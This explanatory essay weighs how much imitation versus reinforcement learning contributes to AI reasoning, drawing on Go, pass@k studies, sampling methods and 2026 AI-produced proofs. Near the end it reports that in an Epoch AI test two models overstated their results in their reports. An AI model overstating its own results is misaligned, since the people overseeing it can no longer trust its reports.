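AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so trained models can produce results that nobody has shown them. But the leading models learn first by imitation and then by reinforcement, and we can't tell from a proof which stage gave them the ability to find it. The clearest comparison comes from the board game Go, where DeepMind trained the same kind of network with each method.

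### One network design, two teachers

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without any human games. Its network gives each possible move a probability and predicts who will win. As in the later AlphaZero, a search program, here running 1,600 simulations per move, improves on the network's first choices. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

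where $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ is the network's prediction of it, $\pi_a$ and $p_a$ are the probabilities that the search and the network give to move $a$, and the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The middle term is log loss with the search program as the expert, so part of this training is imitation, as it was for the chess network Leela. The first term ties it to who actually won.

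For comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). It played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. Both used search, so the difference came from what the networks had learned. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but had also learned from human games.

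Predicting expert moves and winning require different choices wherever most experts are wrong. If 60% of professionals answer a corner attack with a solid move and 10% with a better one, a network that always plays the better move is a stronger player but a worse predictor of professional play. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It also understood "ladders", which human beginners learn early, only late in training.

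In Go, then, learning from human examples made programs stronger at first but weaker in the end. Language is different because a system can't start from random output. A Go program that moves at random still finishes its games, and one side always wins. A program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has one chance in $10^{100}$ of writing a particular sentence of 20 tokens, so it would almost never earn a reward to learn from. Imitation has to come first, if only to make some attempts good enough to reward.

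### Counting the attempts

The usual way to find out what reinforcement learning adds is to give the model many tries at each problem, before and after the training. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@256, the model has probably become better at finding answers it could already produce.

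Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They looked at reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer and the model earns 1 or 0. The trained models were ahead at small $k$, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment they followed a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training and tested it on competition problems it hadn't trained on:

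| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Both columns can be right. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average score for a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts falls from about 96% to 50%.

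Models given hundreds of tries at a problem don't seem to succeed mainly by guessing the right number. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved, and nearly all of those problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The results were similar for programming, where it is hard to pass a set of tests by luck. On a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the reinforcement-trained model solved.

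Further training by imitation did expand what a model could solve. A model trained on the written reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every $k$. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been through reinforcement learning, so the imitating model may have copied abilities that DeepSeek-R1 gained that way.

That complicates the largest comparison from 2026, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), which tested 20 released models against the models their developers had started from. It divided the change in score into three parts: finishing more often before running out of tokens, being right more often when finished, and solving problems the starting model couldn't. At tight token limits, most of the change came from finishing more often. On problems where the trained models had the advantage at about 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting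 models reached 80% with 64,000. When models had enough tokens from the beginning, most of the gain came from being right more often when they finished. Newly solvable problems never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, five still counted as newly solvable after Yang took more samples and read the answers.

But all 20 starting models already reasoned at length before answering, and many had learned to do so by copying models like DeepSeek-R1. Yang's results are good evidence that another round of reinforcement learning adds few new solutions. They are much weaker evidence about how well a model trained only to imitate people would have done.

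### Better answers without more training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more frequent, a better way of sampling answers from the base model should have a similar effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescaling. This makes the base model's likely answers much more likely and mostly eliminates the rest.

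Sharpening the distribution over whole plans differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model starts a rescue plan with "harness" 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two versions, at 30% each. It starts with "belt" the other 40% of the time and always continues the same way. Raising the first-word probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them makes the model start with "harness" 84% of the time. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole plans makes it choose the belt plan 61% of the time, because that is the most likely single plan. Sampling from sharpened whole plans therefore makes the choice of opening words depend on what follows them.

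Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du use an approximation. Their program writes some text, goes back to a random point, rewrites everything after it, and keeps the old or new version by a rule that favours the version to which the base model assigns higher probability. It repeats this many times, using about nine times as many tokens as ordinary writing, and is never given the correct answers. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6%, the sampling method 74.8%, and a version trained by reinforcement learning on similar problems 78.5%. On programming problems, which that training hadn't included, the sampling method scored 57.3% and the reinforcement-trained version 53.7%.

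Later work has made the method much faster. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of up to 12.6 times, with similar or better accuracy, from rewriting only around the points where the model is uncertain. So far, though, the method doesn't seem to work on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

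They then had the base model write each solution, but used the reinforcement-trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of tokens and raised the share of correct solutions from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model on its own. Only forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised the share to 13.2%. Given 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the combination kept more of the base model's variety.

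The 4% figure doesn't measure how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning, because each borrowed word changes what the base model writes next, and the combined solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. The result does show that the base model could do almost all the mathematical writing once something else had made the decisions. But it fits the optimistic view of imitation badly in one respect, because the base model's own first choice of word at those points was usually no substitute for the borrowed one. When Zhang and colleagues used that first choice instead, after the same opening word, the score was only 14.7%.

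### Building new procedures from old parts

Most of these experiments use a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets a score called its advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the successes likelier and the failures less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

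A model that would order the ladder belt once in a thousand attempts would therefore get no useful signal from more than 99% of such groups. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by adding a few demonstrations. In each of three rounds, they looked for problems that the model solved very rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning to a wider set. The demonstrations enabled the model to find new solutions, and reinforcement learning made it find them more reliably. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by half a point.

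*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. It trained some models to reason only forwards from what is given, some only backwards from the goal, and some to do either. Reinforcement learning taught the last group which method suited which problem. The other models improved and then got stuck because they had no better method to switch to.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) makes the best case that reinforcement learning can do more. The researchers invented a small symbolic language with rules for replacing strings, so that they could check every step a model took. For example, one rule might shorten "ae" to "c", and another "bc" to "a". They trained a model on long chains of single steps, then asked it to reduce long strings to a target symbol and rewarded it only for ending on the right symbol. The harder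 strings needed more steps than the model had room to write.

After several thousand rounds of training, the model began to combine steps. For example, it turned "bae" straight into "a", which is valid but never appeared as a single move in its earlier training. It reused these shortcuts and solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, while the original model had solved none of them in 1,024.

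Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy to imitate its own successful attempts. This copy improved faster at first and then levelled off. A successful attempt can contain a faulty step that happened to do no harm, and imitation copies that step along with the good ones. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so steps that are more common in failed attempts become less frequent.

A second experiment with the language model Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logic circuits, gave similar results. The researchers checked nine circuits for a shortcut that training had never required, and the model used it correctly in seven.

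The problems were hard because the model had too little space to write. The original model might have solved many of the same strings step by step if it had been allowed to write more, as Yang's starting models did. So the experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce new methods, but not necessarily that it can solve problems the original model couldn't. The new methods also combined familiar steps, and imitation had to provide some practice in combining them. The methods appeared only if the earlier training had contained chains in which one shortening followed another, and a model that had seen as many shortenings but less chaining didn't develop them to the same degree.

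### Learning what to reject

Demonstrations usually show good actions, not the ones an expert would reject. Log loss raises the probability of the expert's action and lowers that of every other action, but it doesn't distinguish an order that would have been slightly slower from one that would have killed someone.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, used the demonstrations differently. At each recorded step, they had the untrained model propose an action. If it differed from the expert's, they showed the model both actions in random order and asked which was better. The model wrote its own reasoning and was rewarded for picking the expert's action. They then trained it on the demonstrations in the ordinary way and tested it without giving it pairs of actions to compare.

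Across two models and three sets of tasks, adding reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 5.9 points over imitation alone. On household tasks in unfamiliar settings, one model improved from 57% to 67%. The other went from 80% to 84%, which is within the variation between runs. Methods that had the model copy a written explanation of why the expert's action was better did worse in every test. The models seem to have learned more from being rewarded for reaching a judgement than from copying someone else's.

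Surprisingly, the reward recorded only what the expert had done, not anything else about the world. The demonstrations recorded the same thing, so ordinary imitation must have left some of the information in them unused. Because the reward depends only on the expert's choices, the method can't correct an expert. If the commander had always ordered the harness, the model would have been rewarded for preferring the harness, including at the overpass. To learn that the belt is better, it needs a reward that depends on what happens to the woman.

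### What drives a model after post-training

Byrnes's argument about frozen weights applies to models trained by either imitation or reinforcement learning. He also believes that today's language models still run mainly on imitation, even after post-training, though he doesn't hold this view very strongly and hasn't defined "mainly". He relies on roughly the kind of evidence provided by the comparisons of base and trained models, and on research suggesting that much recent progress in AI came from better data.

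One reader replied that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so papers about older models may not stay relevant for long. That seems a fair objection to any confident version of the claim. The studies above used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and they can't show what happens when a leading developer spends far more on reinforcement learning.

The same reader thought Byrnes was blaming imitation itself for a failure to imitate well, since people invent new things and a system that can't is a poor copy of them. Byrnes agreed that language models capture deep knowledge and don't just repeat phrases, but he thought they fail to copy the way people go on learning for years.

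He also doubts that a closed group of language models could keep inventing useful concepts and training themselves on the results. If only the models' own judgment determines which new ideas are kept, he expects their errors to build up until the whole system goes wrong. Another reader mentioned a new system whose success in mathematics seemed to contradict this. Byrnes answered that the system relied on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, while people did mathematics for centuries without such a tool.

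### Proofs from 2026

A checker of this kind contributed to each of the year's best-known results. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, or roughly a century of work if they all ran throughout.

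People dispute where the method came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a plan whose central idea came from people. That would still be remarkable, but it would show less about whether agents can come up with such ideas themselves.

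In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026) reports that about 45% of the papers have computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error.

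On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by an internal version of Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed the proof checkers.

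Outsiders can't run Yue's test on these proofs, because they can't sample thousands of answers from the base versions of unreleased models. Even if they could, "the base model could already do it" would mean very little for a long argument. Suppose a proof depends on 50 hard decisions. By LeCun's formula, a base model that gets each right half the time has about one chance in $10^{15}$ of getting them all right, but if reinforcement learning raises each decision to 95%, the chance becomes about 8%. The base model could make each decision correctly, but it would almost certainly never find the whole proof. An improvement that Yang counts as reliability on a short problem can therefore determine whether a model can solve a long one at all.

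Imitation therefore seems to have supplied most of the mathematical knowledge in these results, and probably many of the moves, but imitation alone probably wouldn't have produced the results. Proof checkers also make large numbers of attempts useful, because a system that rarely succeeds can still solve a famous problem if a computer can recognise the one correct proof in 10,000. The commander at the overpass had no such way to check plans, so 255 bad plans along with a good one would not have helped him.

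Results are weaker where checking is slow and expensive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports.

This was only one task, and the target was hard because researchers publish the methods that worked after many people have tried many others. A single human team with the same budget might also have fallen well short. Still, the task is close to the test this question calls for, since the models had plenty of background knowledge and no precedent for the answer. Even with reinforcement learning, they fell well short of the human method. Two newer models that already knew of that method did better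 but still didn't fully solve the task, so part of the difficulty must have been in making the idea work as well as in thinking of it.
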